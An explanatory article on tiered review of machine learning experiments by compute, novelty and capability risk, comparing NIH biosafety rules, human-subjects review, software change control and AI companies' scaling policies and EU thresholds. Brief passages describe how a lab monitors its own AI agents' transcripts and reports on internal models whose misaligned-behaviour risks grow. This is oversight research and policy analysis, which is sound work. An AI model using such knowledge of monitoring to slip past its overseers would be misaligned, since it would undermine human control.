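# Tiered review of machine learning experiments by compute, novelty and capability risk

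## What tiered review is and the problem it is meant to solve

Tiered review is a way of overseeing machine learning research in which the scrutiny an experiment gets depends on how much computing power it uses, how new it is and whether it might give a model a dangerous ability. Small, familiar experiments go ahead without permission. Others go to one or more reviewers, who may have to approve them before they start. Biologists and medical researchers have long worked under similar rules. In AI, the idea has so far appeared mostly in company safety policies and in laws, some of which impose duties when a model's training computation exceeds a set threshold.

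A frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models) runs more experiments than a review board could reasonably read about, and most of them could not hurt anyone. Reviewing them all would slow research badly, and reviewers who mostly approve harmless experiments may well approve a dangerous one without looking closely. With no review, dangerous experiments would be left to the judgment of the people running them.

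In this setting, an experiment is any machine learning work that trains, modifies or tests a model, from a one-hour test to a months-long training job. A run is one execution of such a job on a computer cluster, and an experiment may need many runs.

### The experiments a frontier laboratory runs

The smallest experiments are often ablations, in which a researcher removes or changes one part of a model or its training recipe, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect. A team might drop one source of training text and see how much worse a small model becomes at predicting sentences. An ablation can run on a few chips and finish within hours.

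A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the team trains the same design several times with increasing amounts of compute and extrapolates from the results. Teams usually compare pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, says that experiments that seem worth their cost go to the people who decide on the big training runs. He says the aim is to reduce uncertainty before those people commit the compute.

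Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text or other data, is usually the largest job. The research group Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the low end of both ranges amounts to about ten million times as many chip-hours as a one-hour test on eight chips.

Post-training follows pretraining and has tended to use much less compute. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. By Kaplan's account, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case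 they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Epoch AI gave a wider range, 1% to 30%, for the extra training that turned OpenAI's general models of 2024 into its o-series reasoning models.

Laboratories also test models without training them. Some tests are sets of questions with known answers. In others, the model acts as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a machine for running code to work through a task in many steps. These tests use inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, rather than training compute, so a review rule that counted only training compute would score them all at zero.

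### How unevenly the computing power is spread

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Engineers measure a chip's speed separately, in operations per second. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the figure for the whole job, though the actual total is somewhat lower because chips rarely run at full speed.

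No frontier laboratory publishes a list of its runs by size, so outsiders can only estimate how the money is divided. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on press reports about documents the company had shown to investors in September 2024. The reported figures for that year were $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research expense spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it took the real research expense as $2 billion and the total for research and development as $5 billion. It separately estimated that the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released, cost about a tenth of that total. The rest paid for "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run, and for other research and development.

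A later paper, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), compares the spending that two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public in January 2026 with the estimated cost of training their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
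| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The exact percentages are unreliable. If OpenAI had spread its research spending over one year, the same arithmetic would give 12%, and three years would give 8%. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially hard to estimate. The percentages are also shares of spending, not of computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending. The broad finding would hold even if the percentages were off by a factor of two or more.

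Whether it still holds for the largest laboratories is harder to say. Epoch AI was still citing its 2024 split for OpenAI in September 2026, by which time OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Those totals include spending outside research and don't separate final runs from experiments. Anthropic did publish one breakdown of its research compute, for a week in July 2026, but it was by purpose, with safety work taking about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

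According to Denain and Wu, the other 90% of OpenAI's spending goes to experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, tests of ideas, and whole models that the company trains but never releases. Some of those runs must be very large, so a review rule that caught only final training runs would miss big jobs as well as most of the spending. A rule with a somewhat lower size threshold might catch most of the spending and still exempt the great majority of runs. Nobody outside the laboratories can check where that threshold lies, because the distribution of run sizes is not public.

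### The steps of a tiered scheme

A tier is a class of experiments that all get the same level of review. A threshold is the value of a measured quantity, most often training compute, at which an experiment moves to a higher tier. A trigger is any fact about an experiment, numerical or not, that moves it up, such as reaching a threshold of 10²³ FLOP or having virology papers in the training data.

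Before submitting a job, the researcher declares the model, the data, the expected compute and the purpose. A rule then assigns the job to a tier based on that declaration. The rule has to be simple enough that two people applying it to the same job would usually agree. Each tier has its own reviewers and timing. The lowest might need only an automatic log entry, a middle tier a colleague's signature, and the top tier a committee's approval before training starts and again at set points during it. If the work later changes significantly, the researcher submits a new declaration and the job gets a new tier assignment.

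Suppose a laboratory uses hypothetical thresholds under which jobs below 10²¹ FLOP go unreviewed and jobs above 10²³ need a committee's approval. A researcher declares an ablation on eight A100 chips for one day, which is about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP at full speed, so the job starts at once. The result is promising, and she asks for 512 chips for two weeks. That is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the request goes to the committee. If she had instead rerun the first job with virology papers as the training text, the compute would have stayed the same, and only a trigger based on content would have stopped it.

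The last step is easy to neglect. Research plans change, so a project classified only at the start ends up with a review that no longer matches the work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes something close to the declaring and sorting steps, but its purpose is to let outsiders verify an agreed slowdown. AI companies would log every workload. The entry for a research job would list its owner, chip type, chip-hours, time window, code and datasets, with pointers to any other jobs the process launched. A mixture of AI and human classifiers would then label each job as capabilities work or not. The labels would determine how the company reports its compute, but would not hold any job back for approval. A laboratory with such a log would still have most of the information that tiered review needs, and the pointers would help reviewers trace a project split across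 many small jobs.

### Why leave small runs alone

Part of the case for tiered review is the number of experiments. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that progress in AI software comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Most ideas are tried in experiments of modest size. The number of experiments seems to be growing. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level in August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025, although the supply of compute had also grown.

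Few people, by comparison, can judge such work. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents gives some idea of the proportions, although it covers what agents have already done, not proposed experiments. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that automatic systems there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that roughly the 50 most urgent, or about one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

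The rest of the case is about expected harm. Let *p* be the chance that an experiment is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do if it went ahead, *d* the chance that a reviewer would recognize the danger and stop it, and *c* the burden of the review, including the delay. Review is worth having when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. For a one-hour ablation on a weak model, *p* and *H* look tiny, while *c* is an hour of a specialist's time and perhaps a day of waiting.

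For a single threshold to sort experiments correctly, expected harm must rise with the measured quantity, or at least exceed the burden of review at some point and stay above it as the quantity increases. If some small experiments are as dangerous as large ones, no threshold on size can sort them correctly.

Tiered review uses compute as an easily measured proxy for risk, which is hard to measure directly. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can also check it. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" in a statement quoted by Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But Heim and Koessler are firm that training compute is an imperfect proxy, which should serve as an initial filter for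 deciding which models deserve a closer look and should not determine by itself what precautions a model needs. They were writing about the regulation of finished models, and their argument is less secure when extended to individual experiments, which vary more in kind.

Small risks also add up. Ten thousand unreviewed runs, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm, carry a combined chance of nearly 10%. Some harms may not be attributable to any single run. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, so doubling research compute with labor held fixed speeds progress by about 37%. Someone worried mainly about the speed of AI development would look at total research compute, which run-by-run review does not address. Tadepalli therefore thinks the evidence favors regulations that restrict total R&D compute.

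### The two errors

A tiered scheme can send harmless work to review or let dangerous work through without it. Heim and Koessler describe the same two errors in law, where a low threshold may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. If a laboratory keeps the same proxy for danger, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, it has to find a measure that tracks the danger more closely or combine several measures.

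Needless review is easier to notice than a failure to review dangerous work. A laboratory can count approvals without conditions and researchers' complaints about the queue, but dangerous work that passed unreviewed leaves nothing to count unless it causes visible harm. A laboratory that adjusts its thresholds by experience will therefore tend to loosen them. The remedy is to examine a sample of the unreviewed work. Dean and Larsen propose something similar, in which the company would publish a description of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to compute. Tiered review would have to drop that weighting, because it would hardly ever pick a small run.

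### How little is public

Very little is public about how frontier laboratories review individual experiments. Company policies and laws mostly concern large models, proposals such as Dean and Larsen's describe what could be done, and comparisons with biology or medicine are analogies. None of these sources is evidence of what happens when a researcher at a frontier laboratory submits an ordinary job.

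The laboratories have begun to publish more about their internal work, though at a coarser level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It gives figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and where compute goes. OpenAI followed in November with a text on managing risk from training to deployment. Techkoll's summary of that text, in *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026), lists alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The summary mentions no rule for sorting experiments, but it is too short to show whether OpenAI has one.

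Outside evaluators see evidence that they cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A register of experiments would raise the same objection, because the code, data and purpose that a reviewer needs are also what a competitor would most like to see.

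## How other fields sort research and changes into review tiers

Biosafety committees, research ethics boards and software teams have sorted work into review tiers for decades. More recently, Stanford University began requiring a review of the work's effects on society as a condition of some research funding, much of it for AI. The rules of all four systems are public, but they are only analogies for machine learning.

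| System | What decides the tier | Who classifies | When review happens | What escapes case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines (recombinant DNA) | Organism, genes and procedure, plus culture volume | The researcher, then a committee | Before the start, or after notice given at the start | Listed low-risk work |
| US human-subjects rules | Risk to participants and type of procedure | Usually ethics office staff or a board member | Before the start | Little beyond the initial check, for eight exempt categories |
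| Software change control | Risk and familiarity of the change | The person requesting it, under house rules | Before the change, in shortened form for emergencies | Routine changes approved in advance |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Reviewers' reading of an ethics statement | A faculty panel | Before the money is released | Nothing within the funding programs it covers |

### Recombinant DNA and the 10-liter rule

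Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have made by joining separate pieces. Any institution that receives money for such work from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) must apply the NIH Guidelines to all its recombinant DNA research, including experiments that NIH doesn't fund. The current version, from April 2024, divides experiments into six categories.

NIH's strictest review category covers giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if that resistance could make a disease harder to control. The researcher needs approval from the NIH Director and the institution's biosafety committee, and NIH must first publish the proposal for at least 15 days of comment. Cloning the gene for a toxin as potent as botulinum requires approval from an NIH office and the committee. Transferring engineered genes into human participants and most genetic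 engineering of disease-causing organisms require the committee's approval. For lower-risk work, such as combining genes from harmless bacteria, the researcher files a registration when the experiment starts and the committee reviews it afterwards. Exempt experiments need no registration.

These categories draw on a ranking of organisms into four risk groups. Group 1 organisms are not associated with disease in healthy adults, while Group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that usually has no treatment or vaccine. The researcher starts from the organism's group and then considers what the experiment will do with the organism. Dengue virus, for instance, needs stricter containment in animal transmission studies than in a culture dish. NIH concedes that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process."

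The researcher makes the initial classification, and the committee checks it for every category except exempt work. Researchers don't have to register exempt experiments, so one who wrongly classifies an experiment as exempt may never learn of the mistake. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) therefore tells researchers who are unsure of the category to register. Experiments that fit none of the other categories go into the one that requires researchers only to notify the committee when they start, so an unforeseen kind of experiment could begin before anyone reviews it. That seems a poor default for a field that changes as quickly as machine learning.

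Under a separate rule on scale, experiments with more than 10 liters of culture, the liquid in which cells grow, need committee approval before they start unless an exemption covers them. Several exemptions for common laboratory organisms, including baker's yeast and the K-12 strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, apply only up to 10 liters. A researcher can grow an exempt K-12 strain in a one-liter flask without telling the committee, but needs its approval to grow the same strain in a 20-liter tank.

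Exceeding 10 liters does not by itself make the precautions much stricter. K-12 grown in large tanks needs no more physical containment than the unmodified bacterium, although the committee can ask for more. An older version of the rules, NIH's *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels*, likewise ties containment above 10 liters to the degree of hazard. Volume therefore triggers the committee's review, but the committee bases most of its requirements on the hazard. Heim and Koessler give training compute a similar role, calling it an initial filter.

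NIH can also move familiar work down a tier. Once the Director has approved a drug-resistance experiment, a later applicant can ask the NIH office to treat a new one as equivalent. If the office finds no substantive difference, and nothing learned since the first approval changes the safety assessment, the new experiment does not need the Director's approval, though the office and the committee must still approve it. A machine learning laboratory that wanted to review novel work more closely could use the same test. Checking only whether someone at the laboratory has done similar work before would be too loose, because a small change to a familiar recipe may be what makes an experiment dangerous.

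NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), researchers could no longer start any covered work just by giving notice. Work with a new organism that has no established classification would need approval from both NIH and the committee, which reverses the current default for at least some unforeseen cases. Most other work would go to the full committee. One member or a small group could approve lower-risk work, such as research with unmodified Group 2 organisms, but would have to report each approval to the committee and could refer hard cases to it. The current Guidelines do not permit this delegation, according to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026). The lowest-risk work would therefore be reviewed earlier than it is now, but by fewer people.

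The draft drops the 10-liter threshold. It lists "large culture volumes" only as an example of handling that may change the risk, alongside needles and aerosols. Committees would have more discretion but would lose a rule that any two people would apply the same way. Approvals would last at most three years, and researchers would need another review before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the current Guidelines will apply until at least spring 2027.

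### Dangerous pathogen research

The US government handles the most dangerous pathogen work separately, mainly by controlling federal funding. A 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

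It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The definition covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more transmissible and reviving an extinct agent. If a project could lead to one of the seven, an independent body must review it before funding to make sure it does not meet the definition.

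The U.S. government describes this as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. A list of named organisms is easier to apply, but it misses any organism that nobody thought to include. Defining the hazard by outcome covers those organisms but requires people to predict results. The policy guides these predictions by defining "potential" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

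Researchers classify their own proposals and must attest to the result in writing. The institution certifies the proposal and the funding agency reviews the attestation. The independent body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, which declare that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. A machine learning laboratory could sample its unreviewed runs in the same way. An institution or researcher who deliberately files a false negative attestation can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. If funded work later appears to meet the definition, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

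The size of a project does not affect any of this. The ban also does not cover purely computational research, even research to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country that the government has classed as a concern.

Much of the system is still being set up. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. An earlier suspension of federally funded research in the "potential" category stays in force until they do and the review body is operating. In a late July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said it was still working with the rest of the government on implementation.

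### Research on people

US rules for research with human participants sort studies mainly by risk to the participants. Most federal agencies that fund such research follow a shared regulation called the Common Rule. It relies on institutional review boards, committees of at least five members that include a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution.

The Common Rule lists eight exempt categories, including ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews with adults, and some reuse of existing records. Somebody still has to decide that a study qualifies as exempt, and some exempt studies need a limited review of how they protect privacy. A study can get expedited review if its procedures are on a published list and it involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the level people face in daily life or in a routine medical examination. One experienced board member can then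 approve it, but only the full board can reject it. All other studies go to a meeting of the full board, where a majority of the members present must approve them.

The Common Rule does not specify who may declare a study exempt. The federal Office for Human Research Protections recommends that institutions not leave the decision to the investigators, who have a conflict of interest. Many universities have review board staff decide. In 2015 federal agencies proposed an online tool that would have let researchers answer a set of questions and rely on the result, but they left it out of the final rule in 2017.

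An AI laboratory would face the same choice. Its cluster software can measure a job's compute without relying on the researcher's word, but it can't establish the job's purpose as easily. The researcher who declares the purpose usually has an interest in starting quickly. A colleague could confirm the declaration in a few minutes, but those minutes would add up over thousands of small jobs.

Researchers must get the board's agreement before they change an approved study, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants. A reviewer can approve minor changes through the expedited route.

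### Software changes and the DORA surveys

Companies that run large computer systems have a similar problem, because a bad update can take a service offline. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on managing IT services, distinguishes standard, normal and emergency changes. A standard change is routine and well understood, such as replacing a failed disk by a documented procedure. Somebody assesses the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it without further approval. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval, which may come from a colleague if the risk is low or from a change advisory board if it is high. An emergency change, such as a fix for a service that is already down, goes through a faster version of the same process, and staff may complete some of the paperwork afterwards.

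The person requesting a change usually proposes its type, and each organization decides which changes its process covers. Standard changes are the type closest to the small runs that a tiered scheme would not review. But the approval covers a specific procedure, so a small change does not qualify if nobody has assessed it.

DORA, a research program on software delivery that has surveyed technology workers since the mid-2010s, has some data on whether outside approval makes software changes safer. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on more than 23,000 responses collected over four years from over 2,000 organizations. It compares teams that needed outside approval for every change, teams that needed it only for high-risk changes, teams that relied on review by colleagues, and teams with no approval process.

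Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. It was not correlated with the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a problem needing a fix. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes, the arrangement most like tiered review, was not correlated with delivery performance.

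DORA's 2019 survey of about 1,000 people had similar results. Respondents whose organizations required formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest performance group. But DORA defined these groups partly by how quickly and how often teams released software, and waiting for a board reduces both almost by definition. More relevantly, the researchers again found no evidence linking formal outside review to lower failure rates.

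Even that result cannot show that outside review is useless. The surveys recorded what people reported about their own organizations, and did not assign some teams to a board and others to peer review. Companies with fragile or critical systems may be more likely to set up boards, so equal failure rates could mean that the boards were helping. A company might also have created its board after a run of failures. The respondents volunteered, so they may not represent the industry.

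These failures were mostly ordinary ones that a team can notice and repair. A dangerous training run might be much rarer and harder to undo, so I would not expect a survey of software teams to settle how an AI laboratory should treat one. Still, given the results, anyone proposing an outside board has some burden to explain what its members would see that close colleagues would miss.

### Stanford's condition on funding

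Ethics boards for human research leave a large gap in the review of AI research. Under the Common Rule, these boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh a study's risks. An AI project that uses no human participants may never reach them.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues described the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Applicants to a Stanford AI funding program had to submit a short statement of their project's main risks to society and how they would reduce them. After the program had judged the proposals on merit, a panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statements. The panel could clear a project or ask for further discussion with the researchers, and the program did not release the money until this process was complete.

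The program has no exempt class and no numerical threshold. Every proposal gets a first reading, and the panel's concerns determine which ones get further review. This works for a few dozen proposals a year but would not for every job on a laboratory's cluster. It might work for the research projects those jobs belong to.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for further discussion on all six large grants and about three in ten of the 35 smaller ones. The most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use, the possibility that someone could use the work to cause harm. In a survey of participating researchers, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

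These answers are encouraging, but they are the opinions of people who depended on the program for money. Nobody knows whether the projects did less harm because of the review. The review also happens only once, near the beginning, when researchers can still change their plans easily but know least about what they will find.

### Size as an addition to hazard

All of these systems sort mainly by the kind of hazard, or by a reviewer's judgment of it. Where a quantity matters, it usually limits how far a lighter tier extends. The 10-liter rule is the clearest example. The human-subjects rules also allow expedited review for drawing blood from healthy adults, provided researchers take no more than 550 milliliters in eight weeks and draw it no more than twice a week. The number of participants, perhaps a closer analogue to the size of a training run, does not by itself move a study to another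 tier.

A machine learning scheme on the same pattern would first sort experiments by the capabilities they might give a model. Runs that used a lot of compute would then lose the lighter treatment, even if they looked harmless. A small run with a dangerous purpose would still go to review.

A fair objection to copying biology this closely is that a biosafety committee can begin with an organism whose effects on people are already known, while a reviewer of a training run often has no such starting point. Compute is one of the few relevant facts available beforehand, which justifies giving size more weight than NIH does. But the researcher also knows the training data, the starting model and the purpose before the run begins, so relying on size alone is not justified.

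## Compute tiers in company policies and laws

NIH uses culture volume to decide which experiments a committee must review in advance. AI companies and legislators have similarly used training compute to decide which models need extra tests, paperwork or safeguards. The first company policies called for new tests whenever compute had grown by a set multiple, while laws in Europe and the United States use a fixed number of operations. Nearly all of these rules apply to whole models, usually ones that a company plans to release, and none specifies which experiments a laboratory should review before they start.

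### The early rule: test again at each multiple

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If the last tested model took 10²⁵ FLOP and the company has since halved the computation needed for the same performance, a new run would reach the fourfold mark at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁵.

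As a safety margin, Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous capability level. In the worst case, a model would just miss the warning level at one test and be almost four times past it in effective compute at the next. That would still leave a factor of about 1.5 before the dangerous level, so training could continue while staff ran the tests. If a model reached the warning level before the stronger safeguards were ready, the company would pause training. If it had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them.

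Anthropic also promised to forecast a model's capabilities internally before each training run, though it did not treat these forecasts as binding. It listed "safety review of new training runs" among the safety procedures to document and test, but did not explain who would do this review or which runs would need one.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set tests at every twofold increase in effective compute. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A run that ended with 100 times the effective compute of the last tested model would have included six tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

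Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, it had not designed its tests in one risk area to establish the sixfold margin, and it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. The company judged the added risk minimal. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed margin and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

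In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the rule had become a clear two-tier scheme. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full assessment. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved as much as they would have with a fourfold increase in compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The company used calendar time for these later improvements because it had no measure of their effect. A model that didn't qualify needed no further testing, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment.

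The full assessment was much more demanding. Staff had to work out how someone might misuse the model, test versions without the usual safety training, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help from them. They also had to forecast how further training would change the results. Anthropic hoped to finish the assessment within about a month.

A laboratory could borrow that two-step structure for experiments, but the fourfold measure would be harder to reuse. Anthropic measured effective compute by a model's performance, which nobody knows until the model is at least partly trained. A reviewer sorting proposed runs by effective compute would have to rely on a forecast.

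### What the companies' policies require now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains no equivalent of the fourfold rule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal model whose risks from misaligned behavior or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets that threshold.

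Two events call for an extra analysis between reports. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds, and it then has 30 days to publish. Both depend on the company's judgment of capability or risk, and the 30 days begin when the model is already in use.

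The policy still uses compute to describe the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, tripling both compute and efficiency in a year gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would fit two years of ninefold growth into one, for a scaleup of about 81 times. If Anthropic saw or expected such a doubling, and AI-run research was a plausible cause, it could conclude that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. This measure applies to the progress of the field's models as a whole and would not sort individual runs into tiers.

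Meta's first framework, from February 2025, defined frontier AI by capability alone. Its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, adds a fixed compute threshold. A general-purpose model that Meta is developing for deployment counts as frontier if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any material fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with less compute also counts if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the framework's risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models elsewhere.

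Once a model counts as frontier, Meta compares it with similar models, tests it during development and usually repeats the tests near the end of training. Two executives then give it a risk rating based on tests of a version without safeguards. If the rating is high, Meta may deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If the rating is critical, Meta must also reduce the risk before continuing development. Under its 2025 framework, Meta was to stop development at that level.

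Some of these tests are themselves tiered. In cybersecurity, a model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it succeeds on fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and stops testing. A model that reaches 75% in any category must then attempt realistic attacks on networks and large code bases. Until those tests are complete, Meta rates the model as high risk and does not deploy it as planned, which gives the developers a reason to finish the tests.

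Meta publishes a new report when it releases a model trained from scratch, or an updated one that used substantially more compute than the last version it reported on. New tools or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in many steps) can also require a new report if they materially increase dangerous capabilities. Smaller modifications keep the original model's rating. Meta doesn't specify how much more compute is substantial or how to judge whether a modification is material. This would make the rules hard to apply to an experiment, because the researcher is often trying to find out how a change affects the model's capabilities.

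Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses changes in capability, rather than a set multiple of compute, to decide when a model needs another full assessment. Google makes the first full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, though it can skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff check checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at the end of a post-training run. They consider the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general tests. Google repeats the full assessment if the change is large enough and could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

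OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include frontier models meant for outside users, significant internal agents, and distilled models (those trained on another model's outputs) that turn out unexpectedly capable. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model at OpenAI's "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

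METR compared the policies of twelve companies and found that nine addressed when or how often to run evaluations. Compute thresholds are less common. Among the four companies discussed here, only Meta now has a numerical one.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

Companies that train weaker models may not need such elaborate testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that such a company could adapt. It starts with simple tests and requires much more once a model scores too high on them.

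Under the template, a company may stay in the lighter tier only while its models score below all the chosen limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The models must also score below all the separate limits on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. In addition, the company must not have trained them specially on chemical or biological data, such as gene or protein sequences.

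METR leaves the limits blank but lists scores to help a company choose them. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. METR recommends setting the limit for such a test well below both scores. These simple tests only approximate dangerous ability, so the low limits are meant to trigger fuller testing before a model becomes dangerous.

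After that, the full measures take effect, and the company must fully evaluate its first model above the threshold, including serious attempts to draw out hidden abilities. It must repeat the evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Before training its leading models further, it must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the next increase in scale will not produce a dangerous capability without the necessary safeguards. An outside organization must approve the safety case, and the company may not train beyond the scale it allows.

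This is one of the few compute-related rules that would stop a run before it begins, but it exists only as a template. METR warns that the full measures may be inadequate for developers at the frontier. The suggested limits are also based on models from early 2024. A company that started from a recent open-weight model, which anyone can download, would probably exceed them before doing any training of its own. The design could still work with newer tests, and its rule about biological data would catch some risky work that a general test would miss.

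### The European Union's compute lines

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model is classified as posing systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends.

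The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the compute threshold to the class on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A provider whose model remains in the class must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and must reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

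A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The threshold is only an indication, so a model above it that can only transcribe speech, for example, would not qualify. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

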